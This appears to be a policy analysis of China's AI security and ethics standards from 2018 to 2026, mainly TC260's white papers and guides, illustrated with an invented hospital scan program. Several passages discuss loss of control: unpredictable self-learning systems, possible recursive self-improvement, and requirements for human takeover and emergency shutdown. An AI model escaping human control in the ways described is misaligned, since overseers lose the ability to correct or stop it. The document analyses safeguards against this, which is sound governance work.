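This is much stronger than anything in CESI's 2018 paper, but TC260's plan for new standards does not mention weapons. That may be because TC260 is a civilian information security body with little say over what armies build.

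### Turning problems into properties

Information security traditionally requires a system to have five properties: confidentiality, integrity, availability, controllability and non-deniability, which means that nobody can later deny what they did. TC260 argues that AI needs a longer list, and links most of the additions to particular problems. It calls for fairness to address bias, transparency and explainability to address black boxes, and robustness to address flawed algorithms. It also calls for controllability to address abuse, and an approach that puts people first to address ethical problems.

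The white paper sets out three principles and eight attributes. "Human orientation" means that AI should aim at human well-being and protect people's dignity, rights and freedoms. "Parity of authority and responsibility" means that designers and operators must be able to answer for the results of their AI, for example by keeping accurate records, allowing audits and correcting what goes wrong. "Classification" means setting different standards for different kinds of AI, according to how mature the technology is and how much security the application needs.

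The first two resemble CESI's 2018 principles, which TC260 says the General Working Group's ethical risk report also kept. CESI had made transparency part of liability, as a way to find out who was to blame, but TC260 makes it a separate property of the system. A user could therefore want an explanation even when nothing has gone wrong.

| Attribute | What TC260 requires | Problem it answers |
|---|---|---|
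| Confidentiality | Unauthorised people cannot obtain models or data at any stage | Model theft |
| Integrity | Nobody can alter, replace or forge any part of the system | Data poisoning and similar attacks |
| Availability | The system does not refuse service without good reason, and recovers quickly after an incident | None named |
| Controllability | People can control AI assets so as to prevent abuse, whether intentional or not | Abuse |
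| Robustness | The system keeps up its performance despite interference or abnormal input | Flawed algorithms |
| Transparency | Users can see how the system works, and can understand and trace its decisions | Black boxes |
| Fairness | Developers form diverse teams and use representative data | Bias |
| Privacy | Personal data rules apply, including clear purpose, consent and minimum use | Privacy risks |

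Non-deniability has disappeared from the list, though the demand for accurate records covers some of the same ground.

The definitions vary in how much they would require of a developer. Engineers already know how to test for confidentiality and integrity. Transparency does not necessarily mean disclosing source code or data, and the amount required may depend on the application. CESI had given companies a similar exemption for their "core parameters." TC260 defines fairness by what developers do and sets no limit on unequal results, so a company with a diverse team and a representative dataset would seem to satisfy the definition even if its system still treated some groups worse.

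### Controllability, and its absence from the definition

TC260's white paper defines controllability as having enough control over AI assets to prevent people from abusing AI, intentionally or unintentionally. This differs from the ordinary English meaning of a "controllable" AI system, which is one that people can direct, correct or switch off. The definition addresses people who misuse a system, and it would cover a system that ignored its operator only if that counted as abuse.

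The international report takes the more usual view that controllability comes from "reliable mechanisms for an operator to take over control from the AI system", as the Bureau of Indian Standards text puts it. The report adds that designers must first decide who gets what control over whose system, since the manufacturer, the user and a regulator may all have a claim. TC260's definitions of transparency and robustness follow the international text almost word for word, so the drafters may have chosen to depart from it on controllability, or the draft they worked from may have had a different definition.

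TC260 says that controllability includes verifiability and predictability. Verifiability means that the system keeps records and that people can test whether it works. TC260 does not define predictability, which might have covered the system's own behaviour.

The chapter on risk ends with a formal definition of AI security, which TC260 adapts from the definition of cybersecurity in China's Cybersecurity Law. AI security means taking the necessary measures to prevent attacks, intrusions, interference, destruction, illegal use and accidents, so that an AI system runs stably and reliably. The system should follow the principles of putting people first and matching authority with responsibility. The measures should guarantee its integrity, confidentiality, availability, robustness, transparency, fairness and privacy.

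That covers seven of the eight attributes, leaving out controllability and the predictability that TC260 had included under it. The omission is odd because the preface opens with Xi Jinping's call to ensure the "security, reliability, and control" of AI.

The omission may be just a slip. The definition already mentions "illegal use", which covers part of what TC260 means by abuse, and accidents, which cover some system failures. But plenty of abuse is legal. A company that drew up a checklist from the definition would have no item for harmful but lawful uses of its product, or for a system whose next action nobody could predict.

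The inclusion of accidents shows that TC260's idea of *anquan* was wider than protection against attackers, but the *AI Security Standardization White Paper* states that AI security "is still a part of cybersecurity".

### Emergence, autonomy and unpredictable systems

The white paper has no category for AI that escapes human control, but a few passages come close to describing this. In the best known, in section 3.2.1 on algorithm models, TC260 writes that neural network algorithms have "emergence" (涌现性) and "autonomy", which can easily turn them into black boxes.

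Emergence means that simple rules produce complex behaviour. No single step determines the outcome, and the earlier steps together don't fully determine it. For "today's weak AI", autonomy mainly refers to self-organising intelligent behaviour. TC260 explains that deep learning algorithms can "learn and evolve" from huge amounts of unlabelled data without programmers intervening.

In *State of AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI paraphrases the passage in more alarming terms, writing that emergence can make the black box problem worse and autonomy can lead to algorithmic "self-improvement". AI safety researchers often use "self-improvement" to mean a system redesigning itself to become more capable, perhaps repeatedly, until people can no longer keep up. If TC260 had meant that in 2019, it would have been a striking claim for a government standards committee.

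The wording in CSET's translation is weaker. "Learn and evolve" could describe ordinary training, in which a model gets better at a task because its developers set it to learn from data. CSET prints the Chinese term for "emergence" but not the one it translates as "evolve". That term might well translate literally as something like "self-improvement", in which case Concordia AI's phrase would be a defensible translation but would still suggest too much.

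The context also favours the modest reading. The passage comes under a heading about explaining the results of algorithms, and in CSET's version both emergence and autonomy lead to the conclusion that people cannot see why the system does what it does. TC260's opening chapter describes today's specialised AI as lacking autonomy and says that human-level AI is still in its infancy. The later reference to weak AI's "autonomy" therefore seems to mean only that programmers do not write its rules by hand.

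Two of the dangers listed under infrastructure are better evidence that TC260 was worried about control. The first is that AI systems often work in complex surroundings with far too many possible states to test, so they may meet situations their designers never considered. The second is that when a system goes on learning after deployment, unsupervised learning may largely determine what it does, and its behaviour may then be hard to predict.

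Here the risk comes from the system itself, with no attacker or careless user involved. But TC260 covers each danger in only about two sentences, among software bugs and insecure hardware, without describing any harm that might follow. The international report gives unpredictability its own heading. Predictability is "necessary, not just desirable" where human safety depends on how people and an AI system interact, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards text. The text also mentions fail-safes and override mechanisms as protection when a model gets confused.

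In the definition of abuse, "uncontrollable security risks" probably refers to how people use AI, not to loss of control over AI itself. TC260 explains that it is hard to control where people apply a new technology. The uncontrollable risk here is the spread of fake faces and voices into crime and the grey areas around it.

The white paper describes stronger ideas in its survey of foreign work on ethics, but TC260 adopted none of them as principles or attributes of its own. The survey lists the Asilomar AI Principles, which researchers drew up at a conference in 2017 and which include value alignment, human control and a ban on an AI arms race. It also covers an IEEE project on the fail-safe design of autonomous systems.

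In one of the company case studies in the appendix, Baidu describes AdvBox, a set of tools for testing models against adversarial examples and strengthening them. In extreme situations, the model shuts itself off and another solution takes over to prevent a misjudgement by the AI from causing harm. TC260's definition of robustness includes "reliable preventive measures" but does not specifically require a fallback like this.

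### No standards for AI itself

TC260 counted standards on security, ethics and privacy as AI security standards, and found that China had "no officially established security standards for AI itself". The committee did have standards for data protection and for particular uses, such as iris and fingerprint recognition, and was working on others for smart homes and door locks. It listed several vehicle electronics projects under autonomous driving, but acknowledged that, strictly speaking, they did not belong there.

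To fill the gap, TC260 proposed a system in six parts:

- Foundations: terms, a reference architecture and basic security requirements.
- Data, algorithms and models: the security of datasets, privacy, and the trustworthiness of models, including robustness, explainability and bias.
- Technologies and systems: open-source frameworks, computing hardware, secure engineering, and techniques such as detecting swapped faces.
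- Management and services: risk management, supply chains, safe operation, and the abilities a service provider needs.
- Testing and evaluation: indicators and methods for checking models, systems and applications.
- Products and applications: self-driving cars, smart speakers, door locks, customer service and the automated assessment of risk.

TC260's plan was a real advance on CESI's 2018 plan, in which only one of the ten standards under "security" had AI in its title. It covers most of TC260's eight attributes, but controllability is again the exception. No standard addresses it by name, and the closest the plan comes to countering the kinds of abuse TC260 had described is the detection of swapped faces. The plan also has no separate section on ethics. TC260 recommended more research on ethical principles, mainly concerning discrimination and bias, and wanted standards to help put the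 principles into practice.

The white paper gave priority to seven standards, covering a reference framework, dataset security, data labelling, model trustworthiness, open-source frameworks, a guide to secure applications, and the abilities of service providers. TC260 wanted to set priorities according to urgent need and in response to security incidents.

That rule makes sense for a committee with limited time, and it explains the attention to door locks. But it also tends to delay work on dangers that have not yet caused an incident. CESI, by contrast, had called in 2018 for assessing dangerous systems before they came into wide use.

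TC260 partly made up for this by also calling for an early-warning mechanism for highly dangerous AI "as soon as possible". Officials would compile a catalogue of technologies, products and applications that could cause serious security problems, sort them into classes and prepare warning plans. A new standard would then set out how to identify, analyse and deal with the risks. In principle the catalogue could include systems that behave unpredictably. But TC260 gave no examples of entries and no test for "highly dangerous", and the standard was not among the seven priorities.

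TC260 suggested that the government use its standards to set up a system to supervise AI products from design to sale, to stop people from using AI illegally or for unintended purposes. It also proposed procurement requirements for AI in telecommunications, energy, transport, power and finance, which could have made voluntary standards binding on suppliers to those industries.

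## TC260's January 2021 practice guide on preventing AI ethical security risks

In January 2021, TC260 issued a short guide entirely about AI ethics. The standards plan it had drawn up fifteen months earlier, in 2019, had no separate section on ethics. The guide sorts AI's ethical risks into five classes and gives instructions to the people who research, build, deploy and use AI. CESI and TC260 had written their earlier white papers mainly for people who plan standards.

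TC260's secretariat released a draft of the guide on 9 November 2020 and allowed two weeks for comments, according to AnJie Broad's *Technology* (2020), a law firm's newsletter. The final version came out eight weeks later, on 5 January 2021.

AnJie Broad translated the draft's title as guidelines on a "Code of Ethics" for AI. TC260 dropped that phrase from the final title, which refers to preventing "ethical security risks" (伦理安全风险). Preventing risks fits a security committee's remit better than writing a moral code, which may explain the change.

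Xu (2021), in *Artificial intelligence developers, suppliers in China receive guidelines on ethical risks*, traces the guide to a 2019 document that called for fairness, security and privacy protection in China's AI industry. Xu does not name the document in the opening lines, but the Governance Principles of June 2019 fit the description.

SESEC told its European readers that Chinese AI standards work had so far dealt mainly with technology and its applications, and that the guide showed China now also took ethical risks seriously. This is a fair description of the standards themselves, since none of the 200 titles in CESI's 2018 list mentioned ethics. SESEC also expected the guide to "ensure that AI is safe and controllable", which is ambitious for a voluntary document.

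### A broad definition of AI

The guide defines AI as the use of a computer, or equipment controlled by one, to simulate, extend or expand human intelligence by perceiving the environment, acquiring knowledge and making deductions. This wording comes from Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2022* (2022), in which lawyers at the Chinese firm King & Wood Mallesons explain China's AI rules.

This definition sets no minimum level of ability or independence, so it could cover a spam filter as well as a self-driving car. That breadth suits a guide about ethics, because a fairly simple program can still treat people unfairly. However, the definition does not distinguish the systems that need the most care.

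Lawyers kept using the guide's definition after China had a national standard on AI terms, GB/T 41867-2022. Han Kun (2024), another Chinese law firm, cites section 2.1 of the guide alongside the standard. By January 2026, TC260 had switched to the national standard in a new draft guide. The standard defines an AI system as an engineered system that produces content, predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that people have set, which avoids the question of what counts as simulating human intelligence.

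### Five classes of risk

The guide's five classes of risk are loss of control, social risk, infringement, discrimination and responsibility. The same five appear in *人工智能伦理风险与治理研究* (2025), a study of AI's ethical risks by 中国电子信息产业发展研究院, an MIIT research institute known in English as CCID. The study defines each class and gives examples and likely causes. CCID does not credit the classes to TC260, but it probably took them from the practice guide, which it lists elsewhere as an important reference for companies seeking to comply with the rules.

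Suppose a hospital uses a program to read chest scans and mark possible tumours for a radiologist to check. The class definitions below are CCID's, and the failures that illustrate them are invented.

| Class | Definition | Possible failure at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Infringement | AI directly violates a person's rights | The manufacturer trains its next model on patients' scans without their consent |
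| Discrimination | AI makes unfair judgements or decisions about particular groups | The program misses more tumours in women because most of its training scans came from men |
| Social | Misuse, abuse or the limits of the technology harm public order | Fraudsters use the program to check whether forged scans will fool an insurer |
| Responsibility | After AI has caused harm, it is hard to settle who is responsible | A patient dies after the program misses a tumour, and the hospital and the manufacturer blame each other |
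| Loss of control | AI's behaviour and effects go beyond what people planned for, understand and can control | The program keeps learning from new scans and starts giving results that nobody expected or can explain |

Some of CCID's examples clearly come from the years after the guide, when chatbots and image generators were common. CCID lists breaches of intellectual property under infringement, and prejudiced language in generated text under discrimination. Under social risk, it includes false information, content that encourages "wrong values", and deliberate abuse that costs people money or causes them distress. These examples are therefore better evidence of how officials' advisers understood the classes in 2025 than of what TC260 meant by them in 2021.

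The classes overlap. If the program misses tumours in women, it discriminates against them and also endangers their health, which CCID counts as infringement. If nobody can say whether the training data or the hospital's scanner was at fault, there is also a responsibility problem. The overlap does little harm if a company uses the classes as a checklist, but it would matter more if a regulator wanted to count incidents by class or attach different duties to each.

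The classes overlap partly because they describe different aspects of harm. Infringement and discrimination concern who suffers and how, loss of control concerns how the harm came about, and responsibility concerns what happens afterwards. When SESEC summarised the ethical and security risks behind the guide, it listed harm to social values, individual rights, fairness and clear responsibility. It did not list loss of control, perhaps because that is more a way for those harms to happen than a separate harm.

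#### Where misuse belongs

CCID's scheme classes misuse and abuse as social risks, along with harm from the technology's own limits. The category therefore includes both deliberate harm, such as a fraudster forging scans, and unintended harm, such as a chatbot getting a medical fact wrong.

Excessive trust in AI is harder to classify. TC260's 2019 white paper borrowed an international definition of "misuse" as relying on AI too much. By that definition, a radiologist who approves every result without looking at the scan is misusing the program, which would make this a social risk. But CCID puts the same behaviour under loss of control. It mentions "cognitive offloading" (letting a machine do one's thinking) and "algorithm superstition" as causes, and says the two main forms of loss of control are people losing the ability to control AI and the decline of people's own abilities.

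CCID's approach makes some sense, because radiologists who lose the skill to read scans can no longer catch the program's mistakes. The hospital has then given up control even though the program is behaving normally. But this makes the category of loss-of-control risk very broad. A hospital that recorded such a risk might have a program that behaves unpredictably, or only staff who rely on it out of laziness.

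#### How much control is enough

TC260's guide applies the loss-of-control class to AI whose behaviour or effects go beyond what its makers and deployers foresaw, understand or can control. CCID's version refers to people in general, not to makers and deployers specifically. TC260's is more useful in practice because one can ask a particular manufacturer or hospital what it expected and whether it could have intervened.

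Both versions leave it unclear whether a system must be beyond foresight, understanding and control, or only one of the three. If a lack of understanding is enough, the hospital's program is a loss-of-control risk from the start, because nobody fully understands how a large neural network reaches its results. If all three are required, the class would cover very few of the systems that existed in 2021. A program that gives inexplicable results would not qualify as long as somebody could switch it off.

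Five years after the guide, Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026) still found "no established definition" of loss of control in Chinese literature on AI. Writers generally treated it as the opposite of control, so anything that fell short of their definition of control counted as loss of control. TC260's wording has the same difficulty, because it depends on what it means to be able to control a system.

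#### Causes and remedies

For each class, CCID lists causes in both the technology and the rules around it. Discrimination can come from prejudice hidden in training data, but also from vague standards for what that data may contain. Infringement can come from AI developers' demand for data and from consent rules that are hard to apply. CCID attributes loss of control to self-learning systems becoming unpredictable and to ethics reviews becoming a formality.

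This addition to the classes is useful because it suggests where to look for a remedy. If the hospital's ethics committee approves every program it is given, better software will not solve the problem.

### Duties for each role

The guide begins with terms and classes of risk, but it is mostly about prevention. According to SESEC, the prevention part sets out basic requirements, followed by separate guidance on research and development, design and manufacturing, deployment, and use. For a model that recognises tumours, a university team might develop the model, a medical software company might turn it into a product, the hospital would deploy it, and the radiologist would use it.

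Dividing duties this way makes sense because each party knows and controls different things. The university team knows which scans the model learned from, and the hospital knows its own patients. Neither alone could tell that those patients differed from the people in the scans and that the program was therefore likely to fail at that hospital. CESI's 2018 white paper had used a simpler division between AI developers and companies that apply AI.

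AnJie Broad reports that the November 2020 draft set out three duties for deployers. TC260 changed at least the title before issuing the guide, so the final wording of these duties may differ.

#### Explaining the system

Under the draft, deployers should give users timely, accurate, complete, clear and unambiguous information about what the system does and its limits, risks and effects. They should also explain how they are using the system and what its results mean.

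The hospital's duty depends on what researchers and manufacturers have done earlier, because the hospital can only pass on what it knows. If the manufacturer has never tested the program on women separately, the hospital cannot warn anyone that the program works less well for them. If the program cannot show why it marked one shadow as a tumour and ignored another, the hospital has to explain a result that its staff do not understand.

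"Complete" disclosure would also be difficult. A full account of a neural network's limits would be very long, and a patient waiting for a diagnosis would probably not read it. As AnJie Broad describes it, the duty does not specify which facts or what error rate a hospital must disclose, so deployers would have to decide for themselves how much is enough.

#### Refusing and stopping

Deployers should also give users a clear and easy way to refuse the system or stop using it. This goes further than transparency, since users may receive a full explanation of a system and still be unable to opt out.

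In a hospital, the definition of "user" matters because the radiologist operates the program but the patient has the most to lose from a mistake. If "user" means only the person operating the program, only the radiologist has the right to refuse it. Giving patients that right would better suit a guide about individual rights.

#### Keeping an alternative

When users refuse or stop using AI, the deployer should offer them an alternative without it "as far as possible". For a hospital that uses AI to help read scans, this costs almost nothing at first, because its radiologists can still read them unaided. But if the hospital later employs fewer radiologists because the AI has made them faster, the alternative becomes slow and expensive, and the hospital could say it is no longer possible. A deployer can thus escape the duty through its own staffing decisions. A fixed requirement, such as a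 maximum waiting time for a human reading, would have prevented this.

#### "Shall" and "should"

AnJie Broad's English uses "should" for all these duties, which makes them sound optional. Chinese standards use *ying* (应) for requirements and *yi* (宜) for recommendations. The usual English equivalents are "shall" and "should", but translators often write "should" for both, so the English wording doesn't show how firm a duty is.

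The difference between *ying* and *yi* clauses in a practice guide matters mainly once a buyer writes the guide into a contract. A hospital that required its supplier to comply could insist on the *ying* clauses, but the supplier could treat the *yi* clauses as advice.

#### No grades of risk

TC260 listed "classification" among its principles in 2019, but SESEC's outline of the 2021 guide includes no grading of systems by how dangerous they are. The five classes describe kinds of harm, so they do not distinguish mild discrimination from severe discrimination.

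Companies seem to have wanted such grades across China's AI rules. CCID consulted more than ten companies, including Huawei, Tencent, 360, JD and Kuaishou. Their shared requests were for regulators to distinguish better between uses and levels of risk, define vague terms more clearly, and make overlapping rules fit together. Companies have an interest in grading because it would free most of their products from the strictest demands, but the request is still reasonable. A hospital that buys both a diagnostic program and an appointment scheduler needs to know which one to review carefully.

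### The January 2026 draft on secure AI applications

Most later references to the guide come from lawyers and researchers, who cite its definition of AI or list it among the documents a company ought to know. These references are weak evidence of whether anyone changed a product because of it. A more practical use appeared in January 2026, when TC260's secretariat circulated a draft for comment of *网络安全标准实践指南——人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), or "AI Application Security Guidelines: General Provisions", numbered TC260-PG-2026NA. CESI is listed first among the drafters, which also include two large state banks, the health ministry's statistics centre, Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and Xiaomi.

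The draft starts with planning. An organisation that wants to use AI should first weigh the likely effects on ethics, its finances and society, and decide whether the project is necessary and reasonable. A note refers readers to the 2021 guide for the effects on ethics.

The 2026 draft is slightly inconsistent about the status of that reference. The guide is only suggested reading in the note, but an appendix lists it among documents whose contents become an essential part of the new text once cited. On a strict reading, anyone who follows the 2026 draft must also follow the 2021 guide. The draft is itself a voluntary practice guide, so this would make the older guide more important but not binding.

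#### Grades, and what they depend on

The 2026 draft includes the grading that companies had asked for. After identifying the risks, the organisation places its application in one of five grades: low, general, relatively large, major or especially major. It then assesses each party's ability to manage AI security at each stage. No party's level may be lower than the application's grade. If the hospital's program belonged in the fourth grade and its manufacturer reached only the third level, the manufacturer would have to improve or the hospital would have to replace it.

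This has the form of a real test, but the draft relies on unnamed national standards to define both the grades and the levels of capability.

Ethics plays a limited part in the grading. The ethical assessment helps the organisation decide whether to go ahead at all, while the grade rests on a separate analysis that combines security risks, the setting and how intelligent the system is. For the security risks, the draft refers to another TC260 document, the *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which may well cover some of the same harms. The draft does not state how serious a problem from one of the five ethical classes must be before an organisation should abandon its plans or move to a higher grade.

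#### The hospital's program from purchase to retirement

TC260 wants people to have final control over AI, and asks organisations to provide for one-click human takeover, a return to an earlier version, and emergency shutdown. A hospital, for example, would have to plan for these before buying an AI system. For a program that only marks scans, takeover would mean little more than a radiologist reading them unaided. A surgical robot would need a much more careful design, because stopping it mid-operation could injure the patient.

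The hospital would also name one person with primary responsibility for security. It and its suppliers would record key decisions, such as which model they chose and where the data came from, so that investigators could trace who was responsible for a serious incident. This addresses the responsibility class of risk. If a patient died after a missed tumour, the records might show that the manufacturer knew it had too few scans from women.

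During development, the manufacturer would work to make the program explainable, fair, robust and aligned with human values. For example, it would have several people label the same data and would check their work, to reduce the effect of any one person's errors or prejudices. For tumours, several radiologists would presumably mark each scan.

A system involved in important decisions should then undergo tests of whether people can understand its results, whether it still works when something interferes with the input, and whether an attacker has planted a back door. If it falls slightly short, the developer adjusts the model and tests it again, but if it falls far short, the developer returns to the design stage. TC260 gives no figures for "slightly" and "far", and the draft sets no general limit on the share of tumours that a program may miss. TC260 may have left some of this detail for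 later guides, since it planned separate documents for particular industries.

Once the program is in use, the hospital would watch for malicious input and repeat the security tests every year. After a serious incident, or a marked change in how it used the program, it would check whether the safeguards still worked and, if not, return to the planning stage. This would help with a program that keeps learning, although annual tests could be too infrequent if the results start to drift in the first week.

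When an organisation such as a hospital retires an AI program, TC260's guide asks it to first help users move to an alternative, because a sudden stop could endanger people. The organisation should then delete the model, training data and user data so that nobody can recover them, except for anything it has a lawful reason to keep.

#### Shutdown and compensation

The draft's clause on shutdown leaves unclear whether organisations must be able to shut a system down or switch to a substitute in a serious security incident, or are only advised to. It uses *ying yi* (应宜), which puts the words for "shall" and "should" side by side. The drafters had probably changed their minds and forgotten to delete one. Where AI shares a physical space with people, the same clause calls for a way to stop it by hand, in case it gets out of control and cannot otherwise be stopped.

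The guide also includes an unusual provision on compensation. It states that AI's unexplained errors make it hard to assign blame, and encourages organisations whose AI could injure people to arrange help in advance. Victims of a serious accident would receive this help at once and without conditions, before liability is settled. Separating help from blame seems a good way to address responsibility risks, which are otherwise very hard to prevent. But the clause is only an encouragement, and it does not suggest how much help to give or who should pay for it.

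Patients otherwise have little standing in the draft. Its four roles are those who supply data, those who build and install AI, those who run it, and those who use it directly and act on its output. The patient in the image does not clearly fit any of these roles, though the radiologist fits the last.

### The Ethics-Safety Guidelines of May 2026

A few months later, TC260 returned to ethics as a subject in its own right, releasing draft guidelines in April 2026 with comments due by the 26th. LexisNexis' *TC260 Seeks Comments on Ethical Security Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0* (2026) is dated 17 April, so the comment period may have been even shorter than in 2020. The final *Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0* followed on 19 May.

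"Ethics-safety" and LexisNexis's "ethical security" both translate *lunli anquan* (伦理安全), the term TC260 had used five years earlier in its 2021 guide. Because the English titles differ, a reader who knew only the English could easily take "ethics-safety" for a new idea.

The *Guidelines* are no more binding than the guide. SESEC's *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines* (2026) describes them as a general reference that creates no new rules and draws on existing law and common industry practice. They should mainly help smaller companies avoid causing harm and incurring compliance costs. SESEC calls them a practice guideline, but their number, TC260-005, lacks the "PG" that marks the practice guides, so they may belong to a different series. Industry again helped to write them. World Internet Conference (2026), an international organisation based in Beijing,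 lists Alibaba, Huawei and the AI developer DeepSeek among the drafters, along with Tsinghua University and CESI.

#### From five classes to six impacts

TC260 now describes six kinds of impact instead of the five classes. They appear in SESEC's *Translation of Official Interpretation of TC260-005* (2026), a summary that the committee published with the *Guidelines*. The table matches each 2021 class with the closest new impact.

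| 2021 class | Closest impact in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | A challenge to "human dominance" |
| Social | Disruption of public order; overreliance on AI and disconnection from others |
| Infringement | Violations of personal safety and privacy |
| Discrimination | Greater prejudice and social polarisation |
| Responsibility | None |
| None | Systemic stress on the environment |

Several of the new categories are clearer than the old ones. Overreliance is now a separate category, so readers no longer have to classify the inattentive radiologist as a case of either misuse or loss of control. Environmental strain is also a separate category. Zhang Linghan, a legal scholar quoted by the World Internet Conference, says it concerns AI's consumption of energy and resources.

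Responsibility is the main omission from the list of six impacts, which no longer has a heading on who would answer for an accident. This is a little surprising, because Fan Kefeng, a vice-president of CESI, named responsibility for decisions as one of the problems that had become more prominent as AI systems grew more independent. TC260 still addresses the subject in part, by asking developers to make their systems traceable and users to fulfil their obligations.

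#### Control, dependence and everyday use

The *Guidelines* have nine principles, including fairness, transparency, privacy, preventing abuse and rejecting monopolies. Human control is both a principle and a minimum requirement. Humans must have leadership over AI applications, with ways to control the system, respond to emergencies and intervene at key stages. According to a passage quoted by the World Internet Conference, organisations should also keep "human judgment, supervision, intervention and correction" in important processes. Mok (2026), in *Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0*, sums up the advice as avoiding "blind reliance on AI" and retaining human judgement.

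A radiologist at the hospital would therefore have to stay meaningfully involved. Life and health are one of the five areas that TC260 singles out, along with social governance, news and information, the production of knowledge, and finance. But the published summary does not explain how to tell meaningful involvement from a quick click on "approve". Tests could include checking how often radiologists disagree with the program, or sometimes showing them a scan with a deliberately incorrect reading.

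Much of the other new material concerns AI that people talk to every day. Under the guide, users should treat AI as a tool to support real life and not let it replace contact with other people. This turned TC260's 2019 concern about companion robots into practical advice. Companies that generate or recommend content should guard against "information cocoons", in which people see only what they already like, and against a decline in people's ability to think.

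#### Fewer roles

The 2021 guide had separate parts for research and for design and manufacturing. The *Guidelines* combine these under "app developers", whose work includes technical innovation and improving algorithms. The combined role reflects how companies often work now, since one developer may train a model, build a product around it and offer it to the public. The other two roles are service providers and users.

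The drawback is that researchers get less separate attention. A university team that publishes a model without any application in mind has to work out whether it counts as an app developer. The team may also be the only party that could have noticed a dangerous ability before anyone built a product with the model.

Under the guide, service providers should guarantee users' right to opt out, much as the 2020 draft required of deployers. They should also collect as little data as they can and have a way to intervene in emergencies. SESEC's translation defines users as people who use AI in their work or daily lives, so it is still unclear whether the hospital's patient counts as one.

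#### Whose interests come first

SESEC reports that the *Guidelines* rank the national interest and social order first, ahead of individual well-being. But one of the nine principles is respect for the right to life, which TC260's own summary explains as "Life Above All Else".

The two are usually compatible, since the state also has an interest in keeping people alive, but they could conflict over something like medical data. If the authorities wanted every patient's scans to track a new disease, the first priority would favour handing them over. The right to life might favour it too, if sharing the scans saved lives, but an individual patient's privacy would count for less than either. The ranking is too general to give hospitals the rule they would need for such cases.

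### More specific guidance

TC260 and other Chinese bodies have since turned to narrower subjects. The January 2026 draft mentioned a planned guide on using AI safely, with its number left blank. On 24 August, probably in the same year, TC260 released advice for individual users. USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline* reports that the advice is to get AI services from legitimate sources and to remember that the answers may be wrong, biased or misleading. This is more practical than telling users to behave ethically, but it leaves them to protect themselves from faults that only a developer can fix.

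Hospitals also have more specific guidance. People's Daily Online's *China issues ethical guidelines for AI medical imaging* (2026) reports on research guidelines that cover algorithm development, trials and use with patients. Rules for a single field can include details that a general guide has to leave out, such as what a trial must show before a program is used to read patients' scans.

TC260's language on loss of control has become much more direct. The preface to its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published in September 2026, warns that AI has begun to improve itself recursively, with each advance speeding up the next. TC260 asks whether the technology's pace and direction will go beyond what people can foresee and control. Foreseeability and control are two of the three tests in its 2021 definition of loss of control, but TC260 was then applying them to particular systems and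 their makers. The new framework also makes preventing loss of control one of its five principles and has an appendix on grading AI risks by severity.

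## The 2020 national guidelines, the 2021 white paper and the standards that followed

The Chinese government published a national plan for AI standards, with a heading for ethics, five months before TC260 issued its practice guide. CESI followed the plan with a list of 215 standards in July 2021, and TC260 published its own list in 2023. These lists are the best evidence of how much of the standards bodies' concern about AI's harms led to usable standards. Concerns about security did so fairly often, especially where they overlapped with data protection, but only one of the 215 entries in CESI's list was for ethics.

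### A plan from five agencies

The 2020 national guidelines had more authority than any of the white papers. The Standardization Administration of China issued them jointly with the CAC, MIIT, the science ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy. The agencies finalized the text on 27 July, issued it on 4 August and put it online on 9 August. The guidelines set out which standards the standards bodies should write.

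Under the 2020 guidelines, by 2021 the standards bodies were to settle the overall design of the national AI standards system and finish preliminary research on more than 20 key standards, in areas that included ethics. By 2023 they were to have an initial system in place, focused on data, algorithms, systems and services. Ten fields had priority, including manufacturing, finance, health care and justice. The agencies also wanted a public platform for testing and verifying AI standards.

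The plan's first target includes ethics as a subject for preliminary research, which does not require anyone to publish a standard. The second target does not mention ethics, so the plan set no deadline for an ethics standard.

The framework has eight parts:

| Part | Main subjects |
|---|---|
| A. Foundations | Terms, reference architecture, testing and evaluation |
| B. Supporting technologies and products | Big data, internet of things, cloud and edge computing, sensors, data storage |
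| C. Software and hardware platforms | Chips, system software, development frameworks |
| D. Key general technologies | Machine learning, knowledge graphs, brain-inspired and quantum computing, pattern recognition |
| E. Key technologies in particular fields | Language, speech, vision, biometrics, virtual reality, human-computer interaction |
| F. Products and services | Robots, vehicles, smart devices, AI services |
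| G. Industry applications | Sixteen fields, from factories and farms to courts and gaming |
| H. Security and ethics | Security and privacy protection, ethics |

SESEC referred its European readers to the earlier six-part framework in CESI's *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper* (2018). The newer framework's two extra parts seem to come mainly from splitting old ones. Chips and software platforms are now separate from cloud computing and sensors, and machine learning is separate from more specialised technologies such as speech recognition. Security and ethics still share one part.

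### What "security and ethics" was to cover

The security half of part H has the same six headings, from basic security to products and applications, as the plan TC260 proposed in its 2019 white paper. The committee's plan had become government policy nine months later, which is perhaps less surprising given that the CAC was one of the five agencies.

The details are also close to TC260's. The Standardization Administration of China and its partners wanted standards on dataset security, data labelling, open-source frameworks, supply chains and the reliability of models. The products they named were smart door locks, smart speakers, customer service and automated risk control. This part of the plan omits self-driving cars, which TC260 had put in the same group, but part F mentions network security for smart vehicles.

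The guidelines give ethics much less attention than security. In the plan's numbered table of 63 areas for standards, six concern security and privacy and one concerns ethics. The guidelines describe ethics standards as dealing with "the impact of AI services on traditional moral ethics and the legal order". They list health care, transport and emergency rescue as the main fields for research, but a box of priorities at the end of the part lists only health care and emergency response.

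The choice of fields is understandable, because a machine in an ambulance service or on a road may affect who gets help first and who gets hurt. But the plan names none of the fields in which TC260 had warned of discrimination in 2019, such as lending and the assessment of crime. It does call for AI standards in courts to speed up trials, with priority given to a uniform data format and deeper analysis of trial data. For policing, it calls for standards on video analysis, biometrics and early warning. It does not call for a check in either case on whether the system treats people fairly.

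Part H is meant to "establish a compliance system for AI" and runs alongside all the other parts, so an ethics standard might apply to courts as well as hospitals. But someone would still have to write that standard, and the agencies told drafters to put urgent uses first and let the market drive the work. An industry that needs its chips and software to work together will probably ask for a standard sooner than defendants will.

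The guidelines' wording also differs from that of the practice guide that followed in January 2021. Two of the guide's five classes, infringement and discrimination, concern harm to particular people, while the guidelines' phrase "traditional moral ethics and the legal order" suggests a concern with protecting existing norms. These concerns can overlap, but a drafter who started from the guidelines would have little reason to think first of the person a system had wronged.

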